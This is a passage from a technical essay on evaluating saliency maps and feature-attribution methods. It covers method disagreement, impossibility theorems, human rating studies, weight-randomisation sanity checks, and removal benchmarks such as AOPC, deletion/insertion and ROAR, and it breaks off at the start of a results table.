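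In an online study, 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, each saw five pairs of conflicting or partly conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. They said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68 percent of cases. The researchers picked the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so this isn't an estimate of how often methods disagree in general. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose which explanation to rely on. They chose KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, 66.7 percent of the time and Gradient × Input, the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, 7 percent.

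Their reasons had little to do with the particular model being explained. About a third cited the method's theory or its publication date, and 23 percent said that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data. Another 32 percent chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Perhaps without noticing, this last group had switched from looking for the model's reasoning to looking for human-understandable evidence, which they then used to decide what the model did.

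One response is to change the model so that explanation methods disagree less often. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks to be accurate and to produce explanations that agree, with the developer controlling how much disagreement remains. This may be convenient for someone who has to present explanations to customers, but two methods can agree on a wrong explanation. The retrained network is also a different model, so its saliency maps don't establish what the original was doing.

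### Eight methods, several neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain much of the disagreement by extending the idea behind the gradient, which approximates the network near one image with a weighted sum. They show that eight popular methods all fit a weighted sum *g* to the model *f*:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\bigl[\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)\bigr]$$

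Here *x*₀ is the input, *ξ* is a random alteration of it, and *ℓ* measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the altered input. Some methods match the outputs and others the gradients, but the larger difference is in the alterations, which define the neighbourhood where the approximation should hold. The min function shows how much this changes the scores:

| Method | Neighbourhood of (1, 1) | Scores |
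|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes | (0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise, here with a standard deviation of 1 | (0.24, 0.24) |
| Gradient × Input | Very slightly dimmed copies | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | All dimmed copies, down to (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Occlusion | One feature deleted | (0, 0) |
| KernelSHAP | Any set of features deleted | (0.5, 0.5) |

SmoothGrad's score of 0.24 is the probability that noise brings the sum below 1, where the function has a nonzero slope. As the noise shrinks to zero, the score approaches zero and SmoothGrad approaches the gradient.

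This explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found on COMPAS. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair adds noise to the input, while the second scales it down. The explanation works less well on photographs, where nearly all the gradient-based methods disagreed with one another, including ones that use similar neighbourhoods. It also leaves out Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, which don't fit a weighted sum of this kind.

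Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem: for any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the best available weighted sum. They prove this by finding an input on which the explanation does badly and choosing a neighbourhood that includes it. Near (1, 1), for example, the gradient's approximation of the min function is "always 1", which is exactly right there but wrong by 1 at (0, 0). The bad neighbourhood may not matter to anyone, but the theorem does mean that nobody can call one method the best without saying which inputs the explanation should cover.

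If the model is itself a weighted sum, that distance is zero and the theorem rules nothing out, but methods can still disagree. For *f* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ at the point (0.1, 1), the gradient is (3, 1) and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives (0.3, 1), which reverses the ranking of the two inputs. Han and colleagues prefer the gradient here because they think a method should recover the model's weights whenever it can. That is a reasonable test for someone who wants to predict the effect of changing an input, but someone who wants to know how much each input contributed to the output of 1.3 would be right to prefer (0.3, 1).

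The choice of neighbourhood also affects benchmarks. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method is good, altering these features should hardly change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark of this kind therefore favours methods whose alterations resemble its own, even when the model is the same.

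### When the scores can't answer the question

Integrated Gradients gives scores of (0.5, 0.5) for the min function. It gives the same scores for the average of *x*₁ and *x*₂, where deleting either feature would halve the output. Someone who has only the scores cannot tell which model produced them.

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general result about this kind of ambiguity. It applies to methods that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sum of their separate scores). Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The models must also come from a moderately rich class, which neural networks easily satisfy.

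A one-feature case shows how the argument works. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and a user wants to know whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output. One model is *f*(*x*) = *x*. Another rises to 1.5 at *x* = 0.75 and then falls, passing through 1 at *x* = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But the small increase raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. If the user sees a score of 1 and answers "it will rise" with probability *p*, they are right about the first model with probability *p* and about the second with probability 1 − *p*, which is no better than guessing without the score. Linearity helps extend this to many features, because when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, Integrated Gradients and SHAP score each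 feature from its own function alone.

The theorem states the limit in terms of sensitivity, the worst-case probability of answering "yes" when that is true, and specificity, the worst-case probability of answering "no" when that is true. For any rule that uses the scores to infer how the model behaves near the input,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A coin toss already reaches 1. Integrated Gradients meets both of the theorem's requirements, but that doesn't make its scores informative. Sarpong and Commey are therefore not quite right to describe the result as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

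The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a user can't rely on Integrated Gradients scores without knowing something more about the model, not that the scores mislead people about most real networks. If the user knows that the model is a weighted sum, they can recover its weights from the scores. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, which isn't complete. The gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change, but the user can't learn from it how small the change must be. Bilodeau and colleagues also found the problem in neural networks trained on real data, so it isn't confined to contrived functions.

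*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what more the user would need to know for an explanation to be informative, meaning that it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. If we know only that the model is a smooth function, the gradient at one point is uninformative, because the function could bend arbitrarily sharply right next to that point. If we also know that its slope and curvature are low, the gradient becomes informative. Similarly, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size but informative for shallow ones. The proofs concern tabular data, and their implications for photographs remain open. Still, they suggest that a saliency map would be more useful with evidence of how stable the model is around the input.

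Even a perfect description of one model may no longer be accurate after retraining. In the watermark collection, a second classifier could use only the animal and be just as accurate as the first, which relies on the watermark. A correct ranking would have to put the watermark first for one classifier and the animal first for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly related features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Completeness here concerns the ranking, not the sum of the scores. The engineer has to decide whether to explain the network they have or whatever their training procedure tends to produce.

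### Name the task first

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that "understanding the model" isn't a well-defined goal until someone names a concrete task, such as finding out how income affects a predicted probability of loan default, or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. The user can then often skip the saliency map and query the model directly. For the watermark, they could erase it from a few hundred photographs and count how many labels change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such simple repeated queries can do better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

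This seems right to me as a rule for settling a question, though it has drawbacks. The number of queries grows quickly when groups of features matter, as in the min function, and erasing part of a photograph can cause distribution shift. The user also has to suspect the watermark before testing it. A saliency map can raise that suspicion, and it may not need to be exactly right to do so, as long as somebody then erases the watermark and checks.

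## Should people judge whether a saliency map is good?

Most people check a saliency map by looking at it. If the classifier's label is "bird" and the bright pixels fall on the bird, the map seems right. Researchers have more formal versions of this check, and they tend to call them all "human evaluation", although they include at least three different tests.

| Test | What people do | Target |
|---|---|---|
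| Rating | Say how good a map looks | Human-understandable evidence |
| Annotation | Mark the evidence in advance, so that a program can compare it with the map | Human-understandable evidence |
| Task | Use maps to predict what the model will do or to catch its mistakes | Model reasoning, as far as a person can get it from the map |

One annotation test, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a region that people marked. Other tests draw a box around the bright part of the map and divide the area it shares with a person's box by the total area the two boxes cover. Two boxes of 100 cells that share 50 cells score 50/150, or about 0.33. For text, DeYoung and colleagues released the ERASER benchmark in 2019, in which people marked the words that justify each label. ERASER scores a saliency method's agreement with those words separately from how much the model's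 output depends on the words the method picked.

That separation matters because an annotation test assumes that an accurate model uses the evidence people marked. An online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists two ways this assumption can fail. The model may have learned a spurious shortcut, such as the watermark in the earlier example, or it may use a valid clue that the annotators didn't think of.

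### Some maps ought to look wrong

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes the standard argument for separating **plausibility**, how convincing an explanation is to people, from **faithfulness**, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. When a model relies on the wrong evidence, its map should look wrong. In the watermark example, the faithful map highlights the corner of the photograph and leaves the animal dark, so a rater would probably call it a bad map, and the pointing game would give it zero.

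Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasoning that the model never used. They therefore propose that tests of faithfulness use neither human ratings nor human-marked answers. Anyone who understood the model well enough to rate an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. Marked answers reflect what a model *should* do, but an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too.

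The first reason is a little too broad, because people can find out what a model uses by erasing the watermark, or by planting the evidence themselves before training. But then they are judging the map by the result of an experiment, not by how convincing it looks.

A high rating for a map that highlights the bird is weak evidence that the map is right. A good classifier probably does look at the bird, but an edge detector would highlight it too. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that a sensible-looking map can come from a sound model described correctly or a flawed model described incorrectly. An odd-looking map is just as ambiguous, as with the butterfly and its leaf.

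*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue, because persuasive explanations benefit whoever gives them. This seems too harsh on a company that has to give its customers reasons they can follow. But those customers need an explanation that is both faithful and understandable, and plausibility alone would not make it either.

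### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues found a way to test one part of faithfulness without knowing the right map. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when somebody destroys that learning.

Their main test replaces the weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until no learned weights remain. After each step, they recompute the map for the same photograph and compare it with the original. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 steps. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others unchanged, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

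They compared maps using rank correlations between the pixels' scores, once with the plus and minus signs and once without. They also used SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness, and HOG similarity, which compares the directions of edges.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, and Adebayo and colleagues judged that both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also barely changed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after several steps, and the unsigned ranking of the pixels stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone looking at an unsigned heatmap could easily have missed the change.

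A second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them, so the network has to memorise the images. Adebayo and colleagues trained it to more than 95 percent accuracy on those images, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients maps changed mainly in sign and still showed the digit clearly.

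A saliency map can look sensible even when the network is untrained. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel values, so the shapes in the photograph appear in the map whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients, and the images remained recognisable. Convolutional networks can also trace edges without any training. In a one-layer network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which units around it are switched on. The same units are on across a plain patch of sky, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern of active units changes at the edge of a wing, so the gradient changes too.

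A method that fails these tests can't help an engineer debug a model, because it produces nearly the same picture for a network that has learned nothing. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. For example, a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator and then printed random dots would pass.

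### Is the check itself sound?

Later researchers mostly accept that a map should depend on the model. They dispute whether the test measures this properly.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the match between trained and random networks' maps to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network's map and a correct map of a trained network may both highlight it, even if the method does depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where correct maps of the two networks would differ. In one, each image joins two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. They trained a ResNet-18 network to about 77 percent accuracy on these pairs. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted both halves with a random network, but only the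 espresso with the trained one.

So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the model, at least on some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check, done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the methods people use in practice. But their evidence is a set of example maps, which the original sanity checks showed can easily mislead. Similarity scores would have made it more convincing.

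Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, have a more technical complaint about the scores. SSIM includes this factor:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Here *σ*<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance between the two maps within a small patch, *σ*<sub>A</sub>² and *σ*<sub>B</sub>² are their variances, and *C*₂ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Low similarity counts as success, so noise does extremely well. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, and Binder and colleagues think this partly explains the gradients' good results.

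Binder and colleagues also object to randomising a network from the top layer down. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When they randomised a single layer in such a network, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The model had hardly changed, so a faithful map should hardly change either.

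This is a good argument against rewarding the fastest change, but it is weaker at the end of the cascade, where no trained layer remains. The Guided Backpropagation maps in the original experiments had barely changed even at that point, which is still evidence against the method.

Binder and colleagues then blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the model's output fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test, the reverse of the order in the sanity check. They acknowledge that blurring also produces unrealistic inputs, so this result doesn't establish which order is right. They advise using weight randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test, and never to rank two methods that both pass.

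Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank, though only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second version doesn't compare maps at all. It randomises the whole network and measures how much the map's complexity *ξ* increases, on the theory that a map of a random model *ê* should be more disordered than the original map *e*:

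$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The complexity is the entropy of the map's scores, which measures how evenly they spread over the possible values. On this version, Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. But a method that assigns random scores didn't always come last, and in some settings it ranked above Grad-CAM. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of all three versions on a scale where 1 is perfect. The averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, and one of the repaired versions usually scored higher than the original.

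Every method they tested changed at least somewhat when the weights became random, so by their reading every method passes the yes-or-no test. The test is therefore of little use unless someone can say how much change is enough.

The answer also depends on the measure of change. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps. After full randomisation, the new and old maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but their top 10 percent of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Similarly, in the original study, Grad-CAM passed overall even though its SSIM scores on ImageNet were as high as those of the two methods that failed.

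Researchers were still using the test in 2026, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the cascade but omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. It found that LIME and KernelSHAP kept a HOG similarity of about 0.86 on two fully randomised networks, although their pixel rankings had little in common with the originals. Both methods score segments whose edges come from the photograph, not the network. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls the test a complementary diagnostic and reports that one method, SplitLRP, kept a HOG similarity of about 0.99 after the last three layers were randomised.

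*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other ways of studying networks. Its title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they hadn't corrected their statistics. The paper recommends also running any interpretability method on a randomised network and checking whether the finding from the trained network stands out from the randomised results. It calls this a low bar, and the sanity checks seem to be one too, since they can expose a method that ignores the model but can't show which of the remaining methods is best.

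### What raters reward

Weight randomisation measures how much a saliency map depends on the model, not what people think of it. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, studied how well annotation and rating agree. For each image, ten people recruited online outlined the areas that best explained the label. Combining the outlines gave a graded mask, brightest where most people agreed. For animals, this was often the face, whereas an ordinary object outline gives the face and the tail the same weight.

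The researchers then produced Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs and asked 200 other people to rate them from 1 to 10. The researchers also scored the maps by their pixel-by-pixel distance from the graded masks and from the object outlines. The ratings correlated at 0.428 with the graded-mask scores and at 0.268 with the outline scores. The graded masks therefore predict people's opinions better, but they account for less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings (0.428² ≈ 0.18), so annotations are only a rough substitute for raters.

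The ratings were also biased. No participant gave any map less than 3, although some maps scored below 0.3 against both kinds of mask. People rated LIME's blocky maps differently from Grad-CAM's smooth ones in a way the masks didn't justify. They also penalized maps more for missing part of the animal than for spilling into the background. This last bias is a serious problem for debugging, because if a boat classifier relies on the water, raters will tend to forgive the highlighted background that reveals the mistake.

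The masks can't reveal this fault either. Mohseni and colleagues trimmed the annotations to the object's exact outline to remove the effects of shaky hands, so no background pixel could count as evidence. They state that their benchmark isn't meant to measure fidelity to the model. It is more practical than ratings because the annotations can be reused for every new method, while a rating study needs new participants each time.

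### Can people do anything with the maps?

There is still a good case for involving people. Even a perfectly faithful map is no use to an engineer or a doctor who can't interpret it. Dembinsky and colleagues, whose review is about automatic metrics, still call human studies the gold standard for whether explanations help people. A NeurIPS reviewer of the ROAR paper also defended such studies. Researchers can measure whether maps help by giving people a task instead of asking them whether the maps look nice. For example, they can compare how often people correctly predict the model's output with and without the maps.

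Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that even this measures faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

The objection applies to tasks in which people see the explanation while they decide. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) avoids it by having a total of 1,150 participants first study photographs with the model's outputs and saliency maps, then predict the outputs for new photographs without maps. Highlighted commas would not help with this task, because people can only use what they have learned about the model in general. Maps helped people work out that a classifier of huskies and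 wolves relied on the background, but no method helped on a set of ImageNet photographs. The husky result is encouraging because many engineers want to use maps to find hidden shortcuts.

Other studies have measured whether maps help people judge individual predictions, with less encouraging results. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested 320 lay users and 11 experts. Overall, saliency maps helped no more than showing people similar photographs from the training set. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people working with the AI and its maps did worse than the AI alone. Automatic scores for the maps also correlated poorly with how well people did, so developers can't safely substitute the scores for a user study.

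*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) ran studies with nearly 1,000 participants on Grad-CAM and three other kinds of visual explanation. The explanations made people trust the model's predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and people had trouble using the explanations to tell which predictions were right.

Other papers also report this over-trust. Mohseni and colleagues describe one experiment in which unfaithful explanations led people to accept wrong predictions, and another in which misleading explanations increased trust among experts in law and criminal justice. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with any explanation, often without examining it. A study that measures trust could therefore give a harmful method its best score. Measuring correct decisions is safer, because accepting a wrong prediction lowers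 the score.

Task studies are also expensive, and participants can't unlearn what they have seen, so each new method or comparison may need new people. The results don't transfer easily. A ranking based on online workers sorting dog images may not hold for radiologists reading scans. Dembinsky and colleagues report that even ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and people's cultural background.

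A poor result is also hard to interpret. If people can't predict a classifier's outputs after studying its maps, the maps may be unfaithful, or they may be faithful but too hard to read. A developer would fix the first problem by choosing another saliency method and the second by changing the display, but the participants' scores alone don't show which change is needed.

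## How do removal tests and ROAR work, and what did ROAR find?

Removal tests delete a map's top-ranked features and use the classifier's own output in place of a human judge. A **fixed-model test** changes only the photographs, not the network, so it needs no further training and takes little compute.

### Flipping and overwriting

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, ran an early removal test on handwritten digits. Almost every pixel in these images is black or white, so the obvious way to remove one is to flip it to the opposite colour. They used a network that labels 99.2 percent of digits correctly. Its score for the right digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance scores first, but only slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance scores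 were closest to zero.

Some of the high-scoring pixels were on blank paper. The gap on the left of a 3 is good evidence that the digit isn't an 8, and flipping the high-scoring blank pixels turned threes into eights. An annotation test that accepted only ink pixels as correct would have counted those blank pixels as mistakes.

Photographs are harder, because no colour reliably means "nothing here". Bach and colleagues point out that a grey box hides a flower well but not a grey road or a koala's fur. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used random colours, on the view that a region matters if replacing it with anything at all lowers the score. Their procedure for one photograph was:

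1. Divide the photograph into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their scores on the map.
2. Record the network's score for the class it predicts.
3. Overwrite the highest-ranked region with random colours and record the score again.
4. Continue down the ranking. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7 percent of the photograph.

This order is "most relevant first", or **MoRF**. A good map should make the score fall early. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) measures how early it falls:

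$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Bigl\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f\bigl(x^{(0)}\bigr)-f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr\rangle$$

Here *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the photograph after *k* removals, *f* is the score for the class, *L* is the total number of removals, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all photographs.

Take an invented photograph of a zebra with only four regions. The table gives the probability of "zebra" after each removal.

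| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Map A** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| **Random order** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| **Map B** | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

For map A, the drops from the starting value are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.50. All three rows end at 0.1 because none of the photograph is left by then. Map B does worse than having no map, and we could not have known that from its AOPC alone. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of several hundred papers, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) therefore call it good practice to include a random ranking.

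Samek and colleagues compared three methods on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. One was Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which all five authors had helped to invent. LRP divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. It ranked first on all three collections, and the gradient ranked last. On one collection the gradient did worse than a random order, which Samek and colleagues attribute to the classifier having been trained on a different collection.

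### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two similar tests that run through the whole photograph. **Deletion** sets pixels to a constant value in batches, starting with the highest-ranked. The score is the area under the probability curve, so lower is better. In the zebra example, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.375 for map A, 0.5 for the random order and 0.6125 for map B.

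**Insertion** works in the other direction, starting from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restoring the sharp pixels in order of importance. The probability should rise quickly, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image because restoring pixels onto a plain background creates sharp outlines, and the classifier might mistake an oval region for a balloon. They didn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often recognise a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible in practice, but neither is a neutral way to remove information.

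The same paper introduced a saliency method, also called RISE. It makes thousands of copies of the photograph, each covered by a different random mask, records the class probability for each copy, and averages the masks, weighted by those probabilities. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. On insertion it scored 0.727, compared with 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE darkens parts of the photograph to make its maps, and the deletion test blacks out pixels to score them. Han and colleagues found that methods score better on a benchmark when they alter images in a similar way to it, so RISE's lead on deletion is partly to be expected.

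Text classifiers have equivalent tests. If *ŷ* is the label the model predicts, then

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x_{\text{top}})_{\hat y},\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x_{\text{rest}})_{\hat y}$$

where *x*<sub>top</sub> keeps only the highest-ranked words and *x*<sub>rest</sub> keeps everything else. Low sufficiency is good, since it means that the top words alone preserve the prediction. High comprehensiveness is good, since it means that the prediction collapses without them.

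### A network that can't read the altered photographs

Distribution shift can distort all these tests. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 that labelled 76.68 percent of unaltered photographs correctly got only 0.5 percent of these right, while random guessing among the 1,000 classes would get 0.1 percent. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53 percent.

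So the remaining tenth of the pixels still contained enough information to recognise most of the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 accuracy points lost. The new networks may rely on different clues from the original, but the result shows that a collapse in accuracy in a fixed-model test is weak evidence that the important pixels are gone.

Comparing each map with a random order doesn't fully correct for the unfamiliarity of the altered photographs, because the effect would cancel out only if every map made them equally unfamiliar. One map scatters dots over the whole photograph while another blanks out a single area, and the network may be more accurate on one than the other.

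Researchers have tried several ways around the problem without retraining. One is to remove the least relevant features first (**LeRF**), so that a good map leaves the output unchanged for as long as possible. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) chose this order in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* because earlier work had found that removing the most relevant features first is more prone to artifacts, to the point where random scores did about as well as real maps. LeRF is useful for testing whether the lowest-ranked pixels are unimportant, but this is not the same as testing the highest-ranked ones. Nauta and colleagues describe another approach, in which a generative network fills the deleted area with realistic content. However, if the rest of the photograph shows a zebra, the network may paint the stripes back in.

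### Is an unfamiliar input really a problem?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but reject Hooker and colleagues' reason. They argue that when a particular trained model's confidence falls after some features are replaced, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the fall, and that asking what the model would have done if it had been trained on such inputs is asking about a different model.

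Hase and colleagues' own objection is about what users expect from an explanation. They call the problem social misalignment, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and a test "removes" a word by replacing it with a placeholder that never occurred in training. The classifier's output for the placeholder comes from the random starting weights and the designer's settings, not from anything the classifier learned, yet every score in the test depends on that output. People expect an explanation to show how the model learned to treat the evidence, so they will misread one that partly reflects a random seed.

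This account of the problem seems better than the original because it explains why a true description of the model can still be the wrong thing to measure. But it doesn't apply to everyone, since an engineer whose cameras get splashed with mud may want to know what the network does with inputs it wasn't trained on.

Counterfactual Training addresses this problem by training the model on altered inputs. For every training example, Hase and colleagues add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words, with the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six text datasets. When they deleted random words from the test examples, the models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. The training also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of deleting a word, which were large for ordinary models. In one case, an ordinary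 model's accuracy was up to 10 points lower when they set a word's internal representation to zeros than when they used the placeholder.

The test scores also changed, and in some cases the ranking of methods did too. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the sufficiency scores with ordinary models were 20.0 for LIME and 11.9 for Anchors, which searches for a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction. Lower is better, so Anchors did better than LIME. With the specially trained models, LIME did better, with 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors. Nobody knows which order is right, but a user choosing between the two methods by these scores would have picked differently depending on whether the model was trained on inputs with deleted words.

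Hase and colleagues also tried a crude method that generates random sets of words and keeps whichever scores best on the test. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. The comparison was unfair to LIME, which doesn't use the test score, but it shows that a method can do very well on a fixed-model test just by searching for inputs that produce a high score.

Unlike ROAR, Counterfactual Training allows tests of individual explanations of the model that people will actually use. But the developer has to adopt it before training the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to test saliency maps for a network already in service.

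### The ROAR procedure

ROAR leaves the original network alone and trains new ones to do the scoring. Hooker and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on the original photographs, and use it to compute a saliency map for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the top *t* percent of pixels with the dataset's mean for each colour channel. They used 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent.
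3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images. Do this five times, since two training runs never give quite the same network.
4. Measure the accuracy of the new networks on the altered test images and take the average.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with two rankings that don't depend on the network. One is random, and the other comes from a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector.

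Lower accuracy indicates a better saliency method, on the assumption that the removed pixels carried the information. A method that lowers accuracy no more than the random ranking does is no better than guessing. ROAR gives one accuracy for each combination of method, dataset and *t*, so it doesn't show whether the map for any particular photograph is right.

Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on three collections: ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs; Food 101, with 75,750; and Birdsnap, with 47,386 photographs of birds. They tested 18 estimators, their term for saliency methods, variants and controls. For each estimator, they altered every collection at five removal levels, and at five more for a reverse test that keeps the top pixels. This produced 180 altered datasets per collection, or 540 in all. They trained five networks on each dataset, for a total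 of 2,700.

There were three base methods: the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Hooker and colleagues also combined each of them with three ways of averaging over noisy copies of the photograph. If *gⱼ* is a pixel's score in the *j*-th of *J* noisy copies (here *J* = 15), the three combinations are

$$\mathrm{SG}=\frac1J\sum_j g_j,\qquad \mathrm{SG\text{-}SQ}=\frac1J\sum_j g_j^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\mathrm{SG\text{-}SQ}-\mathrm{SG}^2$$

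The first is classic SmoothGrad. The second, **SmoothGrad-Squared**, squares the scores before averaging them. It wasn't in the SmoothGrad paper but was the default in the published code. The third, **VarGrad**, is the variance of the scores.

SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad can rank pixels very differently. Suppose one pixel scores 3, −3, 3 and −3 in four noisy copies, and another scores 1 every time. SmoothGrad gives the first pixel 0 and the second 1. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 9 and 0. When a pixel's scores average nearly zero, as Hooker and colleagues found in many images, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give it almost the same score.

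### Worse than a guess

The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, after removing the top 90 percent of pixels and retraining.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
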